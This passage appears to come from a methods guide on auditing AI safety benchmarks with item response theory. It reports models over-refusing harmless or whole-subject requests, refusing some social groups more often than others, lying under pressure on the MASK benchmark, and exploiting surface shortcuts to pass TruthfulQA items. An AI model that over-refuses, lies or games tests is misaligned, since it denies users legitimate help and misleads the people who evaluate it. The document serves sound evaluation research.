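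Models can also habitually refuse a whole subject. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Within each set, the task stays the same, but the target changes from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Across 19 models, refusal rates on these prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

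A model that refused every biology prompt would look perfect on the riskiest third of the prompts. To catch this, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, which subtracts the false alarm rate from the correct detection rate and would be 0 for such a model. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', although it was no better at detecting risky prompts.

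Some of these refusals may not reflect a disposition of the model. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same policy code, and Weidener and colleagues attribute the pattern more to the service they used to access the models than to the models themselves. An auditor who tests through such a service measures the combined behavior of the model and the service.

### When a bias test counts refusal as fairness

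Tests of social bias check for stereotyped answers, and a refusal usually contains none. BBQ, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about social groups, includes some that omit the information needed to answer them, so the rewarded answer is an option such as "unknown". A model that declines every question about race or religion gets full marks on these items.

In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to mean preferences that a model's refusals conceal. They cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 refused 98% of the time on BBQ. In their own test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 73% of the ambiguous questions, and still refused 69% after they removed the "unknown" option. When they altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, refusals without the "unknown" option fell to 37% and stronger biases appeared. On a separate set of questions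 that ask the model to pick a group, the altered model chose "liberal" as the politics of a student admitted to a prestigious university 360% more often than if its answers had been evenly spread.

BBQ correctly treats "unknown" as the right answer when the question lacks the information. But these items cannot distinguish a model with no preference from one that declines to state its preference. The altered model's answers show what refusals may conceal, but they are weaker evidence of how the original model treats people, because the altered model isn't the one in use. Questions whose text supplies the answer are opposed items for the habit of refusing, because a refusal is marked wrong. However, these questions also reward reasoning ability, which is a drawback.

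Refusing can be a form of unequal treatment. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about American and North Korean people with various mental health conditions. They collected 360 responses about feelings in social situations and 360 about practical decisions such as housing assistance. Only Llama 3.1 refused. In the first set, it refused 43 of the 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of the 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. In the second, it refused 58 of the 60 about North Koreans and 33 of the 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76.

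Bias audits often discard refusals before scoring, which hides this difference. Kashif and colleagues included them and applied seven automated instruments: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models acting as judges. Some instruments flagged nearly all responses or none. The two judges that distinguished between responses mostly rated refusals as unbiased, so including refusals made the more-refused group look better treated. Without refusals, one judge flagged responses about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as those about Americans. Including refusals lowered this ratio to 2.03, and lowered the other judge's ratio from 4.96 to 3.78.

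The HurtLex word list appeared to catch the problem, but only because it contained "can", which matched "I can't". A filter for refusals also missed 20 of them because it looked only for straight apostrophes, and some responses wrote "can't" with a curly one. This reduced the 1.76 ratio to 1.15.

A better judge would not solve this, because each instrument evaluates one response at a time and the unfairness is in how often each group gets an answer. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the content score. Their experiment shows that the error can happen but not how common it is, because the refusals came from just one small model.

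### Picking the truthful answer without the question

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. It began as a test of free-form answers, but many evaluators use a multiple-choice version with one correct option and several incorrect ones. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory choose the correct option 79.6% of the time without seeing the question.

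Suppose the options are "It causes arthritis", "It leads to arthritis", "It damages your joints" and "Nothing in particular happens". If only one option can be correct, neither of the first two can be, because they mean the same thing. The last option is the odd one out. These two rules, eliminating paraphrases and choosing the odd one out, accounted for most of the heuristics' success. When Turner had a language model apply them with the questions hidden, it got about two-thirds right, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

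The benchmark's creators responded in January 2025 with *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which pairs each correct answer with a single incorrect one. They also argued that models had probably not been using the shortcuts much, since nearly all of them scored higher with only two options. But a model could make some use of the shortcuts and still score higher on the new version, because guessing earns 50% with two options and far less with five or six. Newer models may also be more inclined to use such shortcuts. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, which compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without the options shown, finds that models trained to reason are especially good at using the options.

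The repaired version still has a shortcut. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple statistical classifier six surface features of each answer, including length, hedging and number of negations. Without the questions or any knowledge of the world, it classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Without the negation count, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly to be expected, since the true reply to a question about a misconception is often "no". HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can spot invented answers, has an even plainer flaw, because its invented answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3.

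Models don't necessarily use a shortcut that exists in the data. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, leaving 476 of 790, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 open-weight models barely changed (rank correlation 0.915), so the shortcut probably hadn't distorted it much.

Training on the data is riskier. Namjoo and colleagues tested this with 131 opposed items, in which the false answer has the negation, hedging and extra length. One language model generated the items, another checked them, and a final check was done by hand. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the full set got only 26.7% of the opposed items right, well below chance, which suggests that it had learned the surface pattern. Trained on the cleaned set, it got 45.0%. Namjoo and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which a language model trained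 to choose between the answers without seeing the question reached 83%, but some of that score reflects knowledge, because a model can often recognize a false statement without the question.

A model's knowledge affects its score on honesty items even when it reads the question and ignores every shortcut. It gets an item wrong if it sincerely believes the misconception, while a model that would readily lie can get the same item right because it knows the answer and has no reason to lie. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, written by the benchmark's creators, acknowledges that the score depends on both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation". It adds that if every developer trained in a strong orientation, a large part of the remaining differences between models would come from capability.

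### Testing honesty under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from knowledge by comparing a model's responses under pressure with its responses to neutral questions. MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking for a press statement that would benefit from the falsehood. Separately, the model answers three direct, neutral questions about the same proposition, plus two indirect ones if the proposition is yes-or-no.

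If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A language model judges which version of the proposition each response supports, and a program compares the results. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, whether or not the belief is true. The honesty score is the proportion of examples on which it does not lie. When Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, their results agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

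Among the models whose lying rates the paper lists, Grok 2 lied most often (63.0%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often (26.6%). Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). An auditor who mistook accuracy for honesty would have concluded that larger models were more honest. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

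Evading the question under pressure is a heuristic that also scores well on MASK, because a model that evades hasn't lied. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest on more than 46% of examples, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet's honesty score was 73.4%. At least 27 points of that score must come from evasions, refusals and cases where it had no consistent belief. A model that refused every pressure prompt would score 100%. Lacking a consistent belief also raises the score, since the model then has no belief to contradict. This could partly explain why larger models score lower on honesty.

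Obedience, by contrast, can lower a model's honesty score. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six types of pressure prompt, several of which amount to instructions. In one type, the model is given facts privately and encouraged to tell the user something else. In another, it has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A model that does as it is told will lie on these items. Such lies are dishonest by MASK's definition, but they may not predict whether the model would lie on its own initiative.

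Tests of deception also tend to focus on false statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks, all of which tested for false statements. Only 18% tested whether a model leaves out something relevant, and three touched on statements that are true but misleading. MASK deliberately excludes omissions. Most honesty tests would therefore miss a model's habit of withholding awkward facts.

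### Preferring one answer to a yes-or-no question

One estimate puts the effect of acquiescence in people at about 10%. To see whether language models share this bias, Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on nine tasks with legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Braun asked each question in several forms. The neutral form offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". Other forms asked whether a clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was.

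In English, the bias was against agreement. Replacing a choice between two named options with a yes-or-no question increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. GPT-4o gave such an answer to 37% of the questions in the two-option form and 63% in the yes-or-no form. In German and Polish, the wording still affected the answers, but with no clear pattern.

Braun concludes that the models are biased toward the word "no" whatever it means, because "no" was also common when the question asked whether they disagreed. But for four of the five models, the published counts fit a tendency to reject the statement better. A model that answers by content should say "no" to exactly one of "do you agree?" and "do you disagree?", for a total of 3,394 across the English questions. GPT-4o said "no" 3,453 times, but the other four models said it between 2,374 and 2,712 times. Those four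 said "yes, I disagree" more often than their neutral answers would imply.

The distinction affects which items are opposed. If models prefer the word "no", an auditor can turn a congruent item into an opposed one by asking about disagreement instead of agreement. If they reject statements, the auditor needs statements the model should accept. Either way, the effect on a score depends on which answers earn credit. Braun found that the bias lowered accuracy where a model had rarely said "yes" wrongly and raised it where the model had often done so. Such fixed preferences also affect personality questionnaires.

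The table lists each habit with the items it helps and hurts. The last column gives the error to expect from a test made up mostly of congruent items. Obedience is the exception, because MASK's items are mostly opposed.

| Heuristic | Congruent items | Opposed items | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing on alarming words | Harmful requests with alarming words; harmless ones without | Harmless requests with alarming words; harmful ones without | Overstates the tendency to refuse harm |
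| Refusing a whole subject | Dangerous requests on the subject | Routine requests on the subject | Overstates the ability to recognize risk |
| Declining questions about social groups | Questions that lack the information needed; free-text answers scored only for biased content | Questions whose text supplies the answer | Hides preferences and unequal service behind a score for fairness |
| Choosing the answer with a negation or hedge | Pairs where the true answer has it | Pairs where the false answer has it | Overstates truthfulness |
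| Evading under pressure | MASK's pressure prompts | Items that reward only a direct, honest answer | Overstates honesty |
| Obeying instructions | Requests for an honest answer | Requests that encourage a falsehood | Understates honesty when nobody asks for a lie |
| Saying "no" or rejecting statements | Plain yes-or-no questions where "no" is rewarded | Plain yes-or-no questions where "yes" is rewarded | Overstates any trait for which most rewarded answers are "no" |

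## Collecting responses and fitting a response model

To look for these heuristics with item response theory, an auditor first needs a response matrix. They have to decide what its rows represent, how to score its cells and which formula to fit. Each decision can create or hide the patterns they later test for.

### What counts as one test-taker

A row could be a model, a dated version of a model, or a model under a particular system prompt (the standing instructions from the company deploying it). Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave twelve models system prompts ranging from an absolute preference for risk to an absolute preference for certainty, and estimated each model's risk aversion under each prompt. Llama 3.3's estimate was 0.78 with no system prompt but ranged from −2.13 to 2.22 across the prompts, so an average over them would describe a system that nobody uses.

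An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, the software that lets a model search, use tools and recover from errors. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Data* points out that the same model performs very differently under different scaffolds on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults. An auditor making a claim about the model, rather than one product built on it, needs rows for several scaffolds.

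A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks through a hosting service. One model's scores on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items differed from its scores two months earlier, compared with the 2.0% expected from resampling. Two entries in the service's catalog were also probably the same model under different names, because they agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with itself on a second run.

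It is therefore safest for each row to represent one model version, accessed through one service over a short period, with one system prompt and one scaffold. Any claim about the model then applies only to that combination until the auditor tests others.

### Models from one developer are not independent

The formulas assume that, given two models' trait levels, one model's response to an item gives no further information about the other's. Models that share training data or a base model can easily violate this assumption. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' pool, five developers supplied 100 of the 192 models.

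Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on a public leaderboard, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Sharing a developer raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across developers, so keeping one model per developer wouldn't make the rows fully independent.

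*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) gives evidence closer to an auditor's situation. After fitting the two-parameter formula, it compared the models' residuals (the differences between each model's actual responses and its predicted chances of passing). Of 276 pairs of models, the two with the most strongly correlated residuals were a pair of Phi models and a pair of Llama models. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had models make rough numerical estimates, could not distinguish error correlations within families from those between families. It did find that each version of the prompt had its own shared errors. An auditor should therefore use identical wording for every row, unless they are studying the effects of wording.

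A pool of models with correlated residuals gives less information about an item's difficulty than the same number of independent models. Suppose 60 models come from six developers, ten from each, and residuals correlate at 0.3 within a developer. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the pool is about as informative as 60/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or roughly 16, independent models. Software that assumes independence will report standard errors about half as large as they should be.

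The auditor can refit the formula leaving out each developer's models in turn and see which conclusions change. This is a better check than deleting the related models, which could hide a keyword habit that one developer's models share. Such a habit is a source of dependence that the auditor wants to find. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, does something similar for item selection. Five models helped choose its items, so for each of their families it rechecks the scores on the items that would have qualified without that family's vote.

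### Judges and cut-offs

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored each response with the judge that its benchmark prescribes, which ranged from a search for fixed phrases (AdvBench) to a language model (HarmBench). When they collected responses from the same models again, the median model's score changed on 2.8% of items in Do-Not-Answer, which uses a trained classifier, and on 25% of items in TruthfulQA, which scores answers by their similarity to reference answers. The 25% figure makes the 33.6% change over two months less striking than the comparison with 2.0% suggests.

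A judge can also favor models from its own developer. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marked wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistake. Judging refusals doesn't involve this kind of answer key, so the effect may be smaller there. But if a judge is more lenient toward its own developer's models on some items than on others, the result will look like differential item functioning (DIF). An auditor comparing developers should use a judge from a developer outside the comparison and check a sample of each developer's responses by hand.

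Many judges give graded scores, so the auditor has to choose the lowest score that counts as a pass. Suppose a judge scores two models on 100 prompts using a five-point scale. Model A gets 5 on 70 prompts and 4 on 30, while model B gets 5 on 80 prompts and 1 on 20. B passes more prompts if only a 5 counts (80 to 70), but A passes more if a 4 also counts (100 to 80). Someone worried about detailed instructions for serious harm would presumably prefer A, which never scored below 4.

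Stewart and colleagues required the top mark. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* and acknowledge that this discards information about severity. A graded-response model would keep that information by estimating a separate threshold for each score level. Stewart and colleagues decided against one because they would have had to estimate all the extra thresholds from the same small pool of models. An easier precaution is to repeat the analysis with a second cut-off and report any conclusion that changes.

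### Items that every model passes or fails

An item that every model passes doesn't distinguish between them, and its estimated difficulty drifts toward minus infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items, along with unanswered ones, reducing their set from 5,255 to 5,067. Spagliardi and colleagues dropped items with a response variance of 0.01 or less. In their pools of 29 to 82 models, that rule removes only unanimous items, since a single failure puts the variance above 0.01. Sometimes a whole dataset is nearly uninformative. Stewart and colleagues set aside three of the four refusal datasets they considered because models passed 92% to 94% of the time on average.

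Removing unanimous items is reasonable when fitting the response model but risky when auditing for heuristics. If every model in the pool has a strong keyword habit, every model may fail the same blandly worded harmful requests. A routine filter would then delete the opposed items that reveal the shared habit. The auditor should read the unanimous items before dropping them from the fit, and include them in any reported refusal rate.

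Gaps in the matrix need similar attention because they are rarely random. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that evaluators sometimes skip a benchmark on which they expect a model to do poorly. In a refusal test, a provider's filter might block the most harmful prompts before the model sees them, leaving blanks where the auditor most needs responses. Even scattered gaps can reduce the number of models available for analysis. Of the 169 models that had answered all eight of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' benchmarks, 35 lacked a valid score on at least one item, so the researchers had to exclude them from analyses that required a complete matrix.

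### Why the fit is unstable

Human examinations often have thousands of test-takers and far fewer questions, whereas safety evaluations usually have far more items than models. Stewart and colleagues' two-parameter fit had 877 unknowns, one for each of 81 models and two for each of 398 items. Each item's difficulty and discrimination were estimated from only 81 of the 32,238 cells in the response matrix. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) included only 24 models.

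With so few responses per item, chance can produce absurd estimates of discrimination. Suppose ten models take an item, and the four with the lowest trait levels fail while the other six pass. A steeper curve between the fourth and fifth models always fits better, so the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. A mediocre item can easily split ten models this way by luck.

The usual remedy is a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values of a parameter are plausible before seeing the responses. The software then finds values that fit the responses and are plausible under the prior. Spagliardi and colleagues used a prior for discrimination with a median of 1 and 95% of its probability between about 0.14 and 7.1. Ten responses are too few to outweigh this prior, so the estimate stays finite.

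Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether priors help by splitting their models at random into two halves and fitting the two-parameter formula to each. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured how much of it remained in the second, averaging over ten splits:

| Benchmark | Discrimination kept without priors | Discrimination kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
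| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, most of the apparent quality of the best items was luck, so an auditor who used such estimates to keep or delete items would be selecting mostly on noise. Even with priors, the best items lost a quarter to a third of their discrimination.

The improvement probably overstates how much more accurate the estimates became. With a prior strong enough to force every discrimination to 1, retention would be 100% and the auditor would learn nothing. Somewhat reassuringly, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most estimates unchanged. Splitting the models at random also puts models from the same developer in both halves, so items could seem to work in the second half because its models are closely related to those in the first. Keeping each developer's models in the same half would be a stricter test.

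More informative responses also reduce uncertainty about items. In simulations, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that this uncertainty fell with the square root of the number of test-takers, so halving it takes four times as many. For any given number of test-takers, it was lowest when each response was a probability instead of a single pass or fail. Most auditors can't find four times as many models, but they can run each prompt several times and record the share of passes.

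### Choosing between one, two and three parameters

The common formulas differ in what they estimate for each item:

| Formula | Chance of passing | Estimated for each item |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter (Rasch) | 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))) | Difficulty b |
| Two-parameter | 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) | b and discrimination a |
| Three-parameter | c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) | b, a and a floor c |

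The floor is the chance that a model with almost none of the trait passes an item. On a four-option question, guessing would put it near 0.25. On a refusal item, a lenient judge or a heuristic could create a floor. The switching model described earlier, which uses only the keyword rule on half of all prompts, would follow the three-parameter formula on congruent items with a floor of c = 0.5. A floor on items that can't be passed by guessing is therefore a reason to look for a heuristic.

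Adding parameters to a formula never worsens its best fit to the existing responses, so the auditor needs a measure that penalizes overfitting. The most direct is held-out prediction: hide some responses, fit the formula to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. A common score for this is log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to the actual response. Stewart and colleagues hid 20% of responses at a time and got a log-loss of 0.470 with two parameters and 0.322 with three. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 63% and 72% for the actual responses.

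Two other measures use only the responses the model was fitted to. With k parameters, likelihood L and sample size n, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 ln L, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is k ln n − 2 ln L. Lower is better for both. BIC penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC does when n is above seven, but analysts disagree about what n should be. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the number of models, so each parameter added about 5.1 to the BIC. Judging by their figures, Stewart and colleagues used the number of responses, so each parameter added about 10.2.

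The studies support different response models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that two parameters gave a better AIC than one on all eight benchmarks, but one gave a better BIC on seven. They chose two, partly because discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, though some of that variation must be noise. A third parameter improved AIC only on HarmBench, and only by 60. In Stewart and colleagues' HarmBench data, it improved AIC by about 8,200 and BIC by about 5,000. The studies used different models, judges and fitting methods, so an auditor can't simply adopt either result.

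When the measures disagree, the auditor should usually rely on held-out prediction, provided the right data are held out. Holding out scattered cells tests whether the formula can fill gaps for models already in the matrix. Holding out whole models tests whether the item estimates work for a new model, which is closer to what most audits need. Holding out all of a developer's models is a stricter test. When there are many parameters, AIC can penalize them too little. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added up to four dimensions, AIC kept improving substantially even after the gains in held-out prediction had become small.

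The two-parameter formula with priors is a sensible default. One parameter may be enough for a very small pool if the second doesn't improve held-out prediction. Estimating the floor needs particular caution, because only failures by models with little of the trait provide information about it. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated items with a floor of 0.2 and estimated it under two different priors. The estimates differed by an average of 0.310 with 1,000 test-takers, and this fell to 0.033 only with 64,000. The paper advises against estimating a floor for any item that more than about 90% of test-takers pass, and recommends always reporting the prior.

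### When more of a trait is not better

None of these formulas lets a higher trait level reduce the chance of passing, which is Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' objection to using them for tendencies. Their two-sided model gives each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

P = A · S(a′(θ − l)) · S(a′(u − θ)), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The first S rises with θ and the second falls. A and a′ correct a defect of the plain product, which never reaches 1 and is especially low for narrow intervals. With a = 1 and limits of 0 and 1, it would peak at only 39%. If r is half the width of the interval, the corrections are:

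a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1  
A = 1 / S(a′r)²

They make the curve steeper for narrow intervals, raise its peak to exactly 1 at the midpoint, and keep it near 0.5 at the limits.

One of their items offers a choice between a red car that gets 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that gets 14.9 and a yellow one that gets 21.2. Yellow is the best choice, but a system with a strong preference for red or blue would choose a worse one. On a scale from −3 (blue) to +3 (red), the item's limits are −2 and +2. With a = 1, a system with no color preference chooses correctly 100% of the time. The rate falls to 90% at −1 or +1, 54% at the limits and 17% at −3 or +3.

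With these corrections, the formula still reduces to the two-parameter one as the upper limit goes to infinity. Because r also goes to infinity, a′ approaches a, and both A and the falling curve approach 1, which leaves S(a(θ − l)).

A language model sets the limits by reading each item against a written rubric, rather than estimating them from the response matrix. An auditor can therefore estimate a single model's propensity without a large pool of other models, though errors in the rubric or the annotation directly affect the result. Estimates can still become extreme because Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used no prior on θ. For o1, under the prompt demanding the most prudence about topics it doesn't know, the estimate was −13.68 with a standard error of 393.

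An auditor should prefer the two-sided model when a system can fail the same item by having too much or too little of the tendency. For example, a user might ask how to tell whether their partner is tracking their phone, and how to secretly track the partner's phone in return. The rewarded response helps with the first request and declines the second. A very compliant system fails by answering both, and a very strict one fails by refusing both.

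The ordinary formula works for a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts if the auditor records whether the model refused, instead of whether it gave the rewarded answer, because a stricter model is more likely to refuse both kinds. Consistent with this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models scoring high on refusing harmful requests tended to score low on answering harmless ones.

The two-sided model also doesn't account for heuristics. An AI model that habitually chooses the middle option would pass the $10, $30 or $500 gamble described earlier, even if it had no particular attitude to risk. And because the formula gives a 100% chance of success at the midpoint, it can't account for failures there caused by confusion or a mistaken judge. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote easy items to limit this problem.

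### What to record

Another team can rerun the audit if the auditor keeps:

- the exact version, developer, known base model, hosting service, system prompt, scaffold and collection dates for each row
- every prompt and raw response, with the sampling settings, length limit and number of repetitions
- the judge's version and instructions, its original graded scores, the cut-off, and any human checks
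- a list of missing cells and of removed models and items, including the unanimous ones, with reasons
- the formula, priors, software version and random seeds
- which responses, models or developers were held out, and the n used for BIC

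## Testing whether one score reflects one trait

Before comparing developers item by item, an auditor needs a score on which to match their models. If that score blends several traits, models with the same score can have very different traits. In Ackerman and Evans's simulation, differential item functioning (DIF) tests flagged 18 of 30 items when test-takers were matched on a score that blended two skills, but none when they were matched on both skills. Even without any heuristic, the same could happen in an audit. If half of a test's items measure refusal of harm and half measure honesty, and one developer's models are stronger on refusal and another's on honesty, a DIF test could flag every item even though none is faulty.

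The auditor should therefore first find out how many dimensions the responses have. Stanford AIMS Lab considers a single score defensible if there is one dimension. If there are more, it recommends reporting a subscore for each or revising the items.

### Comparing eigenvalues with random data

The simplest test starts with the correlations between items across models. The eigenvalues of that correlation matrix measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. They add up to the number of items, and a large eigenvalue means that many items rise and fall together.

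Chance can produce large eigenvalues too, especially with few models and many items. The HarmBench matrix has 81 models and 398 items, and random answers in a matrix of that size would still give a largest eigenvalue of about 10. Parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965, accounts for this by generating many random matrices of the same size. It keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue exceeds the eigenvalue of the same rank in a set share of the random matrices, usually 95%. Stewart and colleagues also matched their random matrices to each item's pass rate.

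A hypothetical 100-item test for the keyword habit illustrates what the method can miss. Items of the same kind correlate at 0.4, and congruent items don't correlate with opposed ones, as happens when the trait and the habit vary equally.

| Test | Largest eigenvalue | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, no habit | 40.6 | 0.6 |
| 50 congruent and 50 opposed items | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 95 congruent and 5 opposed items | 38.6 | 2.6 |
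| Random answers from 60 models | about 5.1 | about 4.7 |

The first three rows assume an unlimited number of models. With 60 models, chance would raise the 2.6 to about 4, which is still below the random value. Parallel analysis would therefore detect the habit in the evenly split test but miss it in the lopsided one, where it distorts the score far more. Finding one dimension is weak evidence unless the test had enough opposed items to reveal a second.

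Randomness in the models' answers can also hide a single underlying trait. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, simulated responses that depended on one trait. The main component accounted for 24% of the variation with one response per prompt and 73% with ten.

The number of models matters as well. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), parallel analysis of five scores from 18 models retained no dimensions. Eighteen models are too few to show much, so this result doesn't mean the scores had nothing in common. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, by contrast, got as many as 22 dimensions from individual items, but they treat that number as an upper bound because the method overcounts when items greatly outnumber models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*,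 warn more generally that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing.

### Exploratory and confirmatory fits

The next step is to fit response models with one, two and more dimensions. With two, the formula becomes:

log-odds of passing = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + z

As in the formula for trait and heuristic, θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's levels on the two dimensions, a₁ and a₂ are the item's weights, and z is how easy the item is. The auditor then compares the versions by how well they predict held-out data.

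Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with 134 models and 5,055 items. They repeatedly estimated the items' properties from four-fifths of the models and predicted the other models' responses. The second column below shows their results converted into the typical probability that each version gave to the actual response.

| Dimensions | Typical probability | BIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
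| 1 | 66.0% | 582,104 |
| 2 | 67.4% | 570,869 |
| 3 | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | 68.4% | 582,976 |

One dimension is clearly too few. BIC is best with two, and prediction improves a little more with a third but hardly at all with a fourth. The gains per response look small, but they are averages over more than 677,000 responses.

These fits were exploratory, meaning every item could depend on every dimension. An exploratory fit can show that one dimension is too few, but it can't show what the others are, because many different sets of dimensions make identical predictions. Stewart and colleagues note this limitation of their own HarmBench analysis.

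In the keyword example, congruent items follow θ + h and opposed items follow θ − h, where θ is the trait and h is the habit. An auditor can describe the models by their trait and habit, or by their tendencies to pass congruent items and to pass opposed ones, and both descriptions fit equally well. Software usually selects the second, because it makes each item depend on as few dimensions as possible. The auditor would then see two factors, perhaps name them "blunt harm" and "subtle harm", and not realize that neither is the trait.

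In a confirmatory fit, the auditor decides beforehand which items depend on which dimensions. For the keyword habit, all items would have a positive weight on the first dimension. Congruent items would have a positive weight on the second, and opposed items a negative one. If this fit predicts held-out responses about as well as an exploratory fit with two dimensions, the labels account for most of the structure. The auditor should also try rival groupings, such as by harm topic or by judge, because more than one may fit.

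Confirmatory fits are informative partly because they can fail. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to sort leaderboard tasks into categories from a theory of human cognitive abilities but could not get an acceptable fit.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

For their main analysis, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate θ for each model on each of their eight benchmarks. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models, out of 192, that had complete data, to explain the correlations between the eight scores with fewer factors. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%. One standard index of fit passed its usual threshold only with three factors (0.97, against a required 0.95).

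| Factor | Benchmarks that define it | Correlation with refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | – |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.01 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.65 |

Models pass OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Their scores on it had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with their scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests. This suggests that the models differ mainly in how readily they refuse anything that looks harmful, because congruent and opposed items correlate negatively when models differ more in a heuristic than in the trait. Under the additive formula with equal weights, the variance of this readiness would be about five to eight times the variance of the ability to recognize harm.

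An average over refusal benchmarks can reward indiscriminate refusal. Suppose a suite has five tests of harm refusal and one of over-refusal. A careful model that passes 80% of each test gets 80% overall. A model that refuses everything gets 100% on the harm-refusal tests and 0% on the over-refusal test, for an average of 83%.

Giving the two kinds of test equal weight would stop the second model from winning, but the average would still hide which models are strict and which are lenient. Reversing the over-refusal score raises the average correlation across HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from −0.18 to 0.78. The combined score is then a coherent measure of strictness but a poor one of safety, because the model that refuses everything would come top. An auditor who wants to know whether models can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones has to report both rates or use a measure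 such as Youden's J.

The same problem can occur within one benchmark. R-Judge tests whether models can tell if records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. Wang and colleagues calculate that a model that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

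With a correlation of 0.01, a model's strictness predicts almost nothing about its level on the truthfulness factor. Individual benchmarks can still be related. For example, scores on the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and TruthfulQA correlated at −0.56. Surprisingly, the truthfulness factor includes Do-Not-Answer, a test of harm refusal that an auditor grouping benchmarks by their stated purpose would have put with HarmBench.

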